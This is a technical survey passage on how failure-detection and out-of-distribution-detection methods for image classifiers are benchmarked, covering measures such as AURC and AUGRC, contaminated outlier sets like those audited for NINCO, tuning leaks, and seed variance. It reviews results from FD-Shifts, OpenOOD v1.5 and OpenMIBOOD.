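Jaeger and colleagues used convolutional networks and vision transformers as classifiers. The scores included MSP, the maximum logit and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and averages the results. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and can use the probability of that option as its score. ConfidNet adds a second network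 that learns to predict the probability the classifier gave the true class.

No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts. Methods from OOD detection led mainly on far new-class shifts, where the images look nothing like the training data and the classifier is always wrong. Other scores beat MSP on particular data sets, but a user who did not know which shift to expect would have had no reason to prefer them.

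### Confidence values that round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in common software puts MSP at a disadvantage. Most neural networks compute with 32-bit numbers, and no 32-bit number lies between about 0.99999994 and 1. Softmax therefore returns exactly 1 when the top logit leads all the others by more than roughly 17.

A classifier might give one image the logits 18, 0, 0 and another 30, 0, 0. In exact arithmetic, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 99.999997% for the first and 99.99999999998% for the second, so MSP ranks the second image higher. In 32-bit arithmetic both come out as 1, and the ranking is lost. The maximum logit is still 18 for the first and 30 for the second, because logits aren't capped at 1.

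For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, computing softmax in 32-bit precision reduced AUROC by about nine points. If a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, as it usually does in software, a loss that large requires ties in at least about 18% of the pairs that match a correct prediction with an error. At least about 18% of the errors must therefore have had a confidence of exactly 1.

Rounding can also make AURC arbitrary, because the error rate at each threshold depends on how tied images are ordered. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which uses AURC to grade selective image classifiers, takes the expected error rate over random orderings of the tied images. This makes the result repeatable but does not recover the ranking lost to rounding.

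Computing softmax with 64-bit numbers moves the limit from a lead of about 17 points to about 37. Another repair avoids the limit altogether by computing

log[sum over all classes j other than the top class of exp(zⱼ − z_top)]

which gives the same order as exact MSP, with lower values for more confident predictions. For the two sets of logits above it gives −17.3 and −29.3. Neither repair needs retraining. Any comparison on a very confident network that skips them may credit a logit score with an advantage that comes from rounding.

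### How AURC weighs confident errors

Three of the four people behind FD-Shifts later criticized AURC, the measure they had chosen for it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to the few errors a classifier makes with the highest confidence.

AURC gives more weight to confident errors because it averages the error rate among accepted inputs across thresholds, and strict thresholds accept few inputs. If only the most confident of ten predictions is wrong, the error rate starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33%, 25% and so on as lower thresholds accept more predictions. That error adds 0.293 to AURC. An error in the least confident prediction affects only the last threshold and adds 0.010.

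Zhou and colleagues derived the weights exactly for an unlimited supply of data. If an error's confidence is higher than that of a share G of all predictions, its weight in AURC is

weight = −ln(1 − G)

The weights average 1 over all predictions, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors. The last column of the table gives G, the weight used in the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose.

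| Share of predictions with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

AURC and its replacement give similar weight to errors made with low confidence, but different weight to those made with high confidence. AURC counts an error in the most confident thousandth of predictions about ten times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking, while the replacement counts it twice as much.

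Zhou and colleagues study how accurately a finite test set estimates AURC, and they train networks to lower AURC directly. They do not treat the steep weights as a defect.

### Counting accepted errors as a share of all inputs

The replacement is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones, and averages the result over thresholds. A value of 0.05 means that, on average across thresholds, 5% of all inputs are misclassified and accepted.

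With wrong answers at ranks 4 and 9, the number of accepted errors at the ten thresholds is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Dividing the sum, 9, by ten inputs and again by ten thresholds gives an AUGRC of 0.09. If the answer at rank 10 is also wrong, the last count becomes 3 and AUGRC rises to 0.10. The table adds two rankings that show AURC failing.

| Wrong answers at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
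|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.09 |
| 4, 9 and 10 | 70% | 0.810 | 0.141 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.429 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The classifier in the last row makes more errors than the one in the third row and ranks them worse. AURC still rates it better, because the third-row classifier is wrong on its most confident prediction. AUGRC orders the two correctly. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions. They also set a basic requirement that a measure should never get worse when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.

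For large test sets, AUGRC follows from accuracy and AUROC alone. Writing a for accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The first term measures bad ranking, and the second is the best that any confidence score could achieve with that classifier. In the original example, the extra mistake at rank 10 cuts the first term from 0.06 to 0.04 and raises the second from 0.02 to 0.045. AUROC registers only the improvement in the first. (The terms add up to 0.080 and 0.085, not 0.09 and 0.10, because the formula assumes so many predictions that no single one matters.)

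AUGRC is also half the chance that, for two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and has the higher confidence. A confidence score that ranks predictions at random gives an AUGRC of half the error rate. AUGRC never exceeds 0.5, however bad the classifier and the ranking are.

### When the choice of measure changes the winner

Traub and colleagues reran FD-Shifts with convolutional networks and 13 confidence scores, and ranked the scores by each measure. On the ordinary test images, the three best scores differed between measures on five of the six data sets. To check whether this was due to chance in the choice of test images, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. The order under each measure was largely stable, so the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

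One reversal on CIFAR-10 can be traced to individual photographs. Deep Gamblers with its abstention score was more accurate and ranked its predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout with entropy, but dropout scored better under AURC. The Deep Gamblers classifier made 446 errors, and four of them, all among its most confident 27% of predictions, caused the first four spikes in its error rate. In the full ranking of methods, Deep Gamblers moves from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC, while dropout with entropy drops from fifth to seventh.

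The team found that the most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled in the data set. The classifier may well have been right about the mislabeled images. AURC therefore gives the most weight to the least reliable test labels, which is a stronger argument against it than the toy examples.

Weighting confident errors heavily can still suit some users. If a hospital acts only on the most confident tenth of predictions, an error among them matters more than one in the middle of the list, and AUGRC averages over thresholds that the hospital will never use. Traub and colleagues accept that the error rate among accepted inputs is the right figure once someone has fixed a threshold. If only a range of thresholds is relevant, they suggest computing AUGRC over that range.

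### The same benchmark under AUGRC

The main result of FD-Shifts still holds under the new measure, as no score consistently beat MSP across all the tests. The table gives AUGRC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. "MSP with dropout" averages the softmax probabilities over many Monte Carlo dropout runs before taking the highest.

| Trained on | Tested on | MSP | MSP with dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet |
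|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ordinary images | 48.0 | 42.8 | 60.3 | 82.0 |
| iWildCam | new cameras | 55.0 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 91.2 |
| CAMELYON-17 | ordinary slides | 8.13 | 5.64 | 8.13 | 4.36 |
| CAMELYON-17 | another hospital | 91.3 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 54.6 | 53.1 | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 187 | 176 | 200 | 192 |
| CIFAR-100 | with Tiny ImageNet | 203 | 202 | 195 | 200 |
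| CIFAR-10 | ordinary images | 4.93 | 4.56 | 5.56 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted images | 67.9 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| SVHN | ordinary images | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.43 |
| SVHN | with CIFAR-10 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 48.6 |

AUGRC values in different rows are not comparable, because AUGRC depends on how many test images the classifier gets wrong. The classifier gets all new-class images wrong, so adding more of them raises AUGRC for every score.

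The maximum logit beats MSP only in the two rows that add new classes. It does worse on corrupted images and on photographs from new cameras, where the classifier can still be right. It can also do worse on new classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers, MSP scored 334 and the maximum logit 337 (lower is better).

ConfidNet's rank depended heavily on the test data. It came first of the 13 scores on tissue slides from another hospital, but last on iWildCam's camera-trap images, both on ordinary images and with new cameras. Testing on only one of these datasets would have given a misleading picture of ConfidNet. On ordinary iWildCam images, its AUGRC was 71% higher than MSP's. AUGRC does not separate the effect of the score from that of the classifier, and the classifiers differed in this comparison, since the best ConfidNet version for iWildCam used dropout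 in training and the best MSP version did not.

Averaging over dropout runs improves MSP in ten of the eleven rows. The averaged score is still a softmax score, so it fits the claim that softmax baselines performed best, but it requires running the network many times for each image.

### Scores that FD-Shifts left out

FD-Shifts did not test the energy score, clipping methods such as ReAct or training on outliers, and one of these could have been a better error detector. The study also predates OpenMix and most of the combined scores described in a later section, some of which beat MSP. It used only image data sets, and its CIFAR networks were small by current standards.

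*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) closed part of this gap by testing 22 scores under the FD-Shifts protocol, including the energy score and eleven computed from penultimate-layer activations. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. For each setting, the paper lists all the scores that a statistical test on ranks could not separate from the best.

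Scores based on probabilities were the best at finding errors on familiar images for both network types. These included MSP and GEN, which computes a generalised entropy from the softmax probabilities. On convolutional networks, the confidence outputs that some training methods add also did well. Neither the energy score nor the activation-based scores outperformed the probability-based ones, so, at least among these scores, FD-Shifts had not left out a better error detector.

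The detectors ranked differently on unfamiliar images. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the maximum logit were the most consistent top performers on near-OOD images, and scores based on distances and directions among the activations did comparatively better as the images became less familiar. On vision transformers, the top performers were mostly scores that measure how much of an activation pattern is lost when it is reconstructed using a simpler model of the training data.

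The near-OOD result partly reflects how the test treats familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left these images out of the OOD comparisons so that detectors would get no credit for flagging them. FD-Shifts counts them as failures. Since MSP is good at finding such errors, leaving them out removes one of its advantages. The choice makes sense for studying OOD detection separately, but a deployed classifier receives both OOD inputs and familiar images that it misclassifies.

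Bernhardt et al. (2022) reached a similar conclusion for medical images in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. None of the scores they tested consistently beat a softmax baseline at detecting misclassified images, and better OOD detection did not necessarily bring better error detection.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested another family of scores missing from FD-Shifts. These scores measure whether the classifier's answer changes when the image is altered slightly. Kalita and Singh used six mild alterations, including a small rotation, blur and added noise, and combined the share of unchanged answers with the average change in confidence. On clean images, the combined score did worse than MSP, on average, in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was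 5.7 points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

They explain the failure with a short proof. An alteration can change the answer only if it closes the gap between the top logit and another one. With logits of 8, 2 and 1 the gap is 6, so the top logit might have to fall by 3 while the second rises by 3. In general,

gap between the top two logits ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

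where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example the length is √(3² + 3²), or 4.24, and √2 × 4.24 is exactly 6. The gap is already visible in the unaltered output. Altering the image can therefore add information only if, for a given gap, the logits of wrong answers move further than those of right ones. They hardly do. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

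The scores did help on images that made softmax confidence unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the check for changed answers found errors better than the logit gap did, but it had no such advantage on kinds of shift absent from its training. The check also separated clean images from images altered to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 83%. MSP reached only 37%, which means it usually gave the altered images higher confidence than the clean ones.

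## Faulty test images and tuning on test outliers

A comparison of detectors can go wrong when researchers pick the outlier images, tune each detector's settings or train the classifier, all before they choose a performance measure. Many of the standard outlier images for ImageNet show objects from classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured how common this is.

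### ImageNet objects in the outlier sets

They count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, even in the background. The usual tests rely on outliers meeting this definition, since every accepted outlier counts as a mistake. They inspected 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets by eye and ignored the unclear ones.

Some test sets include whole classes that match a training class under another name. For example, the Places set has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from a training class. A photograph labelled "striped" may show a zebra, and one labelled "table knife" may also show a plate.

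Five of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. Their creators left out the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, but the remaining classes still overlap with them. For example, "police dog" is a separate class, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds, which are one of the 1,000 classes.

### What a perfect detector would score

Suppose a share c of the "outliers" really shows known classes, and a perfect detector scores these images like any other familiar ones. AUROC compares a random familiar image with a random outlier. With probability 1 − c the outlier is genuine and the detector ranks the pair correctly. With probability c both images are familiar, so the order is a coin toss:

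AUROC = (1 − c) · 1 + c · ½ = 1 − c/2

The threshold for FPR95 accepts 95% of familiar images. It rejects every genuine outlier but accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones:

FPR95 = 0.95c

If 20% of the images labelled as outliers actually contain known objects, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 19%. A worse detector that misses those objects and rejects all the images labelled as outliers gets 100% and 0%, so it scores better than the perfect one.

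The table shows the results of the formulas for nine of the sets. SSB is the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects classes from ImageNet-21K by how closely they relate to the known classes.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
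| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 84.0% | 30.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

On the Places images, the published results for ReAct and LINe show acceptance rates of 33.9% and 28.5%, lower than a perfect detector would have by this standard. Even if every image they accepted showed an ImageNet object, ReAct rejected 43% of the images with such objects and LINe rejected 52%. Many of these objects are small or half hidden, so even a good detector might give them low scores. Still, part of the apparent progress on this set may come from overlooking known objects.

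The same reasoning works for an imperfect detector. If it accepts a share F of the genuine outliers,

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95c

Removing the mislabelled images lowers the measured FPR95 by c · (0.95 − F), so the drop is larger for a better detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this pattern with a vision transformer. Cleaning the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis method. Cleaning the Places sample lowered it by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

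The formula also implies that contamination shrinks the gap between two detectors to 1 − c times its true size, without changing their order. However, the order can change if one detector recognises the known objects better than the other. In one example, a vision transformer confidently identified a pole beside an empty desert road, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture and gave it low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

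### A cleaned test set

The authors built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and researched the difficult cases. For instance, they decided that a northern elephant seal is not a sea lion, partly because it has no visible ears. The screen showed a vision transformer's top five guesses for each image to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. This may have made them more likely to notice objects that such a network recognises.

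They tested eleven detection methods on NINCO. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over NINCO's 64 classes. Relative Mahalanobis is the distance to the nearest training class minus the distance to the training data as a whole. Relative cosine compares the direction of an image's activations with the average direction for each training class. "Extra data" means that the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

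| Classifier | MSP | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, extra data | 51.9 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 45.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, extra data | 47.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 97.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 62.1 |

Only the relative Mahalanobis and cosine methods improved fairly consistently on MSP. The energy score helped the ViT-B by 15 points and hurt the ConvNeXt-B without extra data by 24. ReAct accepted nearly every outlier on the ResNet-50. This network is 80.4% accurate, so it is not the copy of about 75% accuracy on which ReAct had done well. (The next section takes up the effects of training.)

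Several rankings on NINCO differed from those on the older sets. For one vision transformer, the best method changed from ViM to Mahalanobis, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's activations deviate from the directions in which training images vary. NINCO also contains different classes, so contamination may not have caused every change. Results on cleaned samples of the eleven older sets varied from set to set but led to similar overall conclusions about methods and classifiers.

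Even the best detector, the Mahalanobis method with a ViT-B, failed on some classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The seal is distinguishable in principle, since a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified it correctly in 92% of the photographs.

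### Plain black images

The same paper includes 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind that any good detector should reject. Some of the images are entirely black, white or grey, like those a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

With a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis method and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, whether or not the classifier had extra training data. With the ViT-B, ViM accepted all the white images and 46% of the grey ones. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. MSP rejected every black, white and grey image on the three classifiers for which the paper gives detailed results.

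Methods that do well on photographs can therefore fail on much simpler inputs. An average over all outliers could hide this, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Published results are also hard to compare because papers use different outliers. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets in over 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, specifies which images to use for each purpose.

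| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Outliers for tuning | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | other OpenImage-O images | 800 other ImageNet classes |
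| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | other OpenImage-O images | none |

For the CIFAR tests, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the known classes, but the ImageNet tests still include SSB-hard and Textures. At the contamination rates found in the audit, a perfect detector would average about 89.6% AUROC on the near-OOD sets and 94.5% on the far ones. ASH scores 95.7% on the far sets, slightly more than a perfect detector would.

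The main finding is that no method is best in every case. The table gives AUROC in percent. RotPred trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as its class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
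| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| RotPred | 92.7 | 96.6 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

Methods that change how the classifier is trained did best on CIFAR, while post-hoc methods did best on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points for far-OOD images but by only 2.2 for near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD images has been slower partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD images.

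The full-spectrum test, which adds altered images of known classes to the familiar set, is much harder. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop on near-OOD images, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Those figures are hard to interpret when a system needs correct answers. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary images but only 54.4% on the enlarged familiar set. A detector is therefore scored as right for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong, while FD-Shifts would count each one it accepts as a failure.

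### Choosing settings on the test outliers

In a fair test, researchers choose a detector's settings without seeing the outliers it will be tested on. Zhang and colleagues cite several papers that broke this rule, including the one that introduced ODIN. A setting that suits the test outliers may not suit the ones a deployed classifier receives, so the published score is too optimistic.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that the best cap on activations for ReAct depends on which outliers it has to detect. They also found ODIN unstable because the amount of noise it adds must be carefully chosen.

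OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on outliers that are separate from the test outliers. Under this setup, ODIN did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 82.9% against 88.0% on near-OOD images and 88.0% against 90.7% on far-OOD images. The original ODIN paper used different networks, so the separate tuning outliers may not be the only reason ODIN did worse here.

Even with this remedy, the tuning outliers often come from the same collection as the test outliers, though they show different things. For ImageNet, both the tuning outliers and one of the far-OOD test sets come from OpenImage-O, so a detector can still benefit from settings that suit the look of that collection.

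### Training outliers that resemble the test

Outlier exposure (OE) creates a similar problem if the training and test outliers share classes. The network then learns to recognise the test classes directly, which is ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this fault. To build TIN-597 for v1.5, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes.

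Training outliers can resemble test outliers even when the two sets share no classes. On CIFAR-100, OE with TIN-597 reached 88.3% AUROC on near-OOD images, compared with 80.3% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between TIN-597 and the Tiny ImageNet test images. On far-OOD images, OE reached only 81.4%, less than KNN's 82.4%.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring distances between images in the network's features. On CIFAR-10, OE raised MSP's average AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. They attribute much of this success to how close the training outliers lie to the test outliers.

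They then tried OE on larger tasks, using the maximum logit as the score. One classifier had to detect unseen bird species. Its AUROC on the easier species was 88.3% with ordinary training, 79.2% with scenes as training outliers and 75.2% with 15 million varied photographs as outliers. On SSB-hard, AUROC was 75.1% with ordinary training, 75.6% with the scenes and 72.6% with the varied photographs. The bird result is clearer evidence because so many SSB-hard images show known ImageNet objects.

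### Marks left by resizing

The way image files are prepared can also make outliers easy to detect. LSUN-R and TIN-R are shrunken versions of the LSUN scene dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues exclude both because visible artefacts make detection trivial. A detector can identify these images from their artefacts alone, regardless of content. As noted earlier, differences in resizing can spoil training outliers in the same way.

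Wang and colleagues still included resized LSUN images among their six outlier sets for CIFAR-10. ODIN's AUROC was 96.2% on those images and 83.8% on textures. The two sets also differ in content, so this gap does not measure the effect of the artefacts.

### Training the same network again

Even with sound test images and fair tuning, a ranking of detectors may depend on chance in training. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Accuracy stayed close to 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The table shows how well five of their seven detectors spotted images of house numbers.

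| Detector | Average AUROC | Gap between best and worst run | Range of ranks among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 3.3 points | 1–3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% | 4.8 points | 1–5 |
| Energy score | 84.3% | 4.8 points | 2–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 23.0 points | 4–7 |
| KNN | 76.8% | 50.0 points | 1–7 |

KNN ranked first with some seeds and last with others. Szyc and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating where the training images lie in a space of about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class. KNN and the Mahalanobis method need that estimate, whereas a classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, which are stable.

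Three published versions of a ResNet for CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the maximum logit's AUROC with house numbers as outliers ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. The ranking on house numbers also depended on when training stopped. Picking a different random sample of outliers changed AUROC by only about one point.

Logit scores are not always more stable than other scores. The team trained BERT, a language network, to classify news articles, using eight random seeds, and used science and technology articles as the outliers. Accuracy stayed close to 97.5% across the seeds, but AUROC varied by 35.7 points for MSP, a logit score, and by 14.8 for KNN.

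The gap between training runs can be much smaller than 50 points. In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over three training runs. That benchmark used a ResNet-18 with 95.1% accuracy and averaged over four outlier sets, whereas the seed experiment used a much deeper network. Researchers therefore need several training runs to tell whether one method's lead over another is due to chance. OpenOOD's own ImageNet-1K results for post-hoc methods use only one trained copy of each network.

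### One threshold for all outliers

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each outlier set, which nobody can do in practice.

They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. With a separate threshold for each outlier set, chosen to make the two error rates equal, ODIN's error rates were 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet, 4.4% on LSUN scenes and 18.5% on house numbers. The table shows the results with a single threshold for all three sets.

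| Detector | How they set the threshold | Familiar images rejected | Tiny ImageNet accepted | LSUN accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | accept 95% of familiar images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN | equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | accept 95% of familiar images | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP | equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

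ODIN would accept half of the house numbers, which is hard to tell from its AUROC of 89.9% on them. FPR95 as used here sets the threshold from familiar images alone, so the threshold stays the same for every outlier set. The reverse version, which fixes the share of outliers caught at 95%, needs a new threshold for each set.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure called AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A lower AUTC means that the scores of familiar images and outliers are more clearly separated. Two imaginary detectors with a perfect AUROC had AUTCs of 5.2% and 42.7%, because the first left a wide gap between the groups and the second hardly any. But rescaling a score changes its AUTC without changing any decision the detector could make. Comparing the AUTCs of an energy score and MSP would therefore depend on the method chosen for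 rescaling the energy score to between 0 and 1.

### A reversal on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on medical images. Its three classifiers recognise dividing cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The near-OOD images include other types of tumour, other surgical instruments and brains with strokes. The table compares the average near-OOD AUROC, in percent, with OpenOOD v1.5's for ImageNet-1K. MDSEns applies the Mahalanobis method to many layers and combines the distances.

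| Method | Medical images | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.1 | 49.7 |
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| KNN | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| ReAct | 58.7 | 77.4 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| MSP | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Energy score | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| DICE | 44.5 | 73.1 |

The classifier was often more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on unfamiliar images of robotic surgery.

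Gutbrod and colleagues warn that MDSEns's lead is misleading. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so the method easily detects a different scanner or stain. It did much worse on a type of tumour photographed with the same scanner at the same institution as the training images. The tuning also favours MDSEns, because it learns how much weight to give each layer from validation outliers that come from the same near-OOD collections as the test outliers.

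*OpenMIBOOD* also disagrees with the full-spectrum rule that a detector should accept covariate-shifted images. A hospital may have too little data to make a classifier reliable on images from a new scanner, in which case a warning about those images is useful. The paper therefore reports separately how well each method distinguishes covariate-shifted images from ordinary ones.

### The benchmarks in 2026

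OpenOOD v1.5 remains in use. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (May 2026) uses the benchmark's ImageNet outliers and full-spectrum images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (September 2026) tests methods on OpenOOD, *OpenMIBOOD* and ICONIC-444. It searches for new settings on each benchmark because most methods' original settings suit everyday photographs.

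Researchers have also found faults in the familiar images. The most popular large benchmarks take these from ImageNet's validation set, where Rozumnyi and colleagues found their 655 outliers, 1.3% of the set's 50,000 images. If a benchmark counts those outliers as familiar, even a perfect detector can reach an AUROC of only about 99.3%, by the reverse of the earlier argument.

SSB-hard, which the May paper still uses as a near-OOD set, causes a much larger distortion than this. *probly* (2026), a November paper about a software toolkit, describes SSB-hard's classes as "semantically similar but disjoint" from those of ImageNet-1K, although the 2023 audit found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images it sampled.

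## How the classifier's training changes the ranking of detectors

Two networks with the same design and training images can produce very different activations if one learned from plain photographs and the other from blended or distorted versions of them. A detector that works well on one network may fail on the other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the size of this effect by varying only the training recipe of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet.

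### Fifty-six versions of one network

They collected 56 trained networks, none of them trained with OOD detection in mind:

- 1 uses the original ResNet-50 recipe.
- 15 use adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.
- 22 use data augmentation, which distorts, restyles or blends the training images.
- 7 first learned features by comparing images with one another.
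- 10 use newer recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.
- 1 keeps random convolutional filters and learns only the rest.

They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and retuned the adjustable ones for each network, using separate validation images. Five of the eight outlier sets were OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet. The other three were MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, which served as "extreme" outliers, and NINCO's synthetic unit tests.

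### Accuracy is a poor guide

The table shows why the more accurate classifiers here are not always better at detecting outliers, contrary to what several earlier studies had found. The AUROC values are percentages averaged over all detectors and outlier sets.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, largest alterations | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 |
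| SupCon (draws images of a class together) | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| timm A3 (newer combined recipe) | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of one image) | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| TorchVision 2 (newer combined recipe) | 80.92 | 74.33 |

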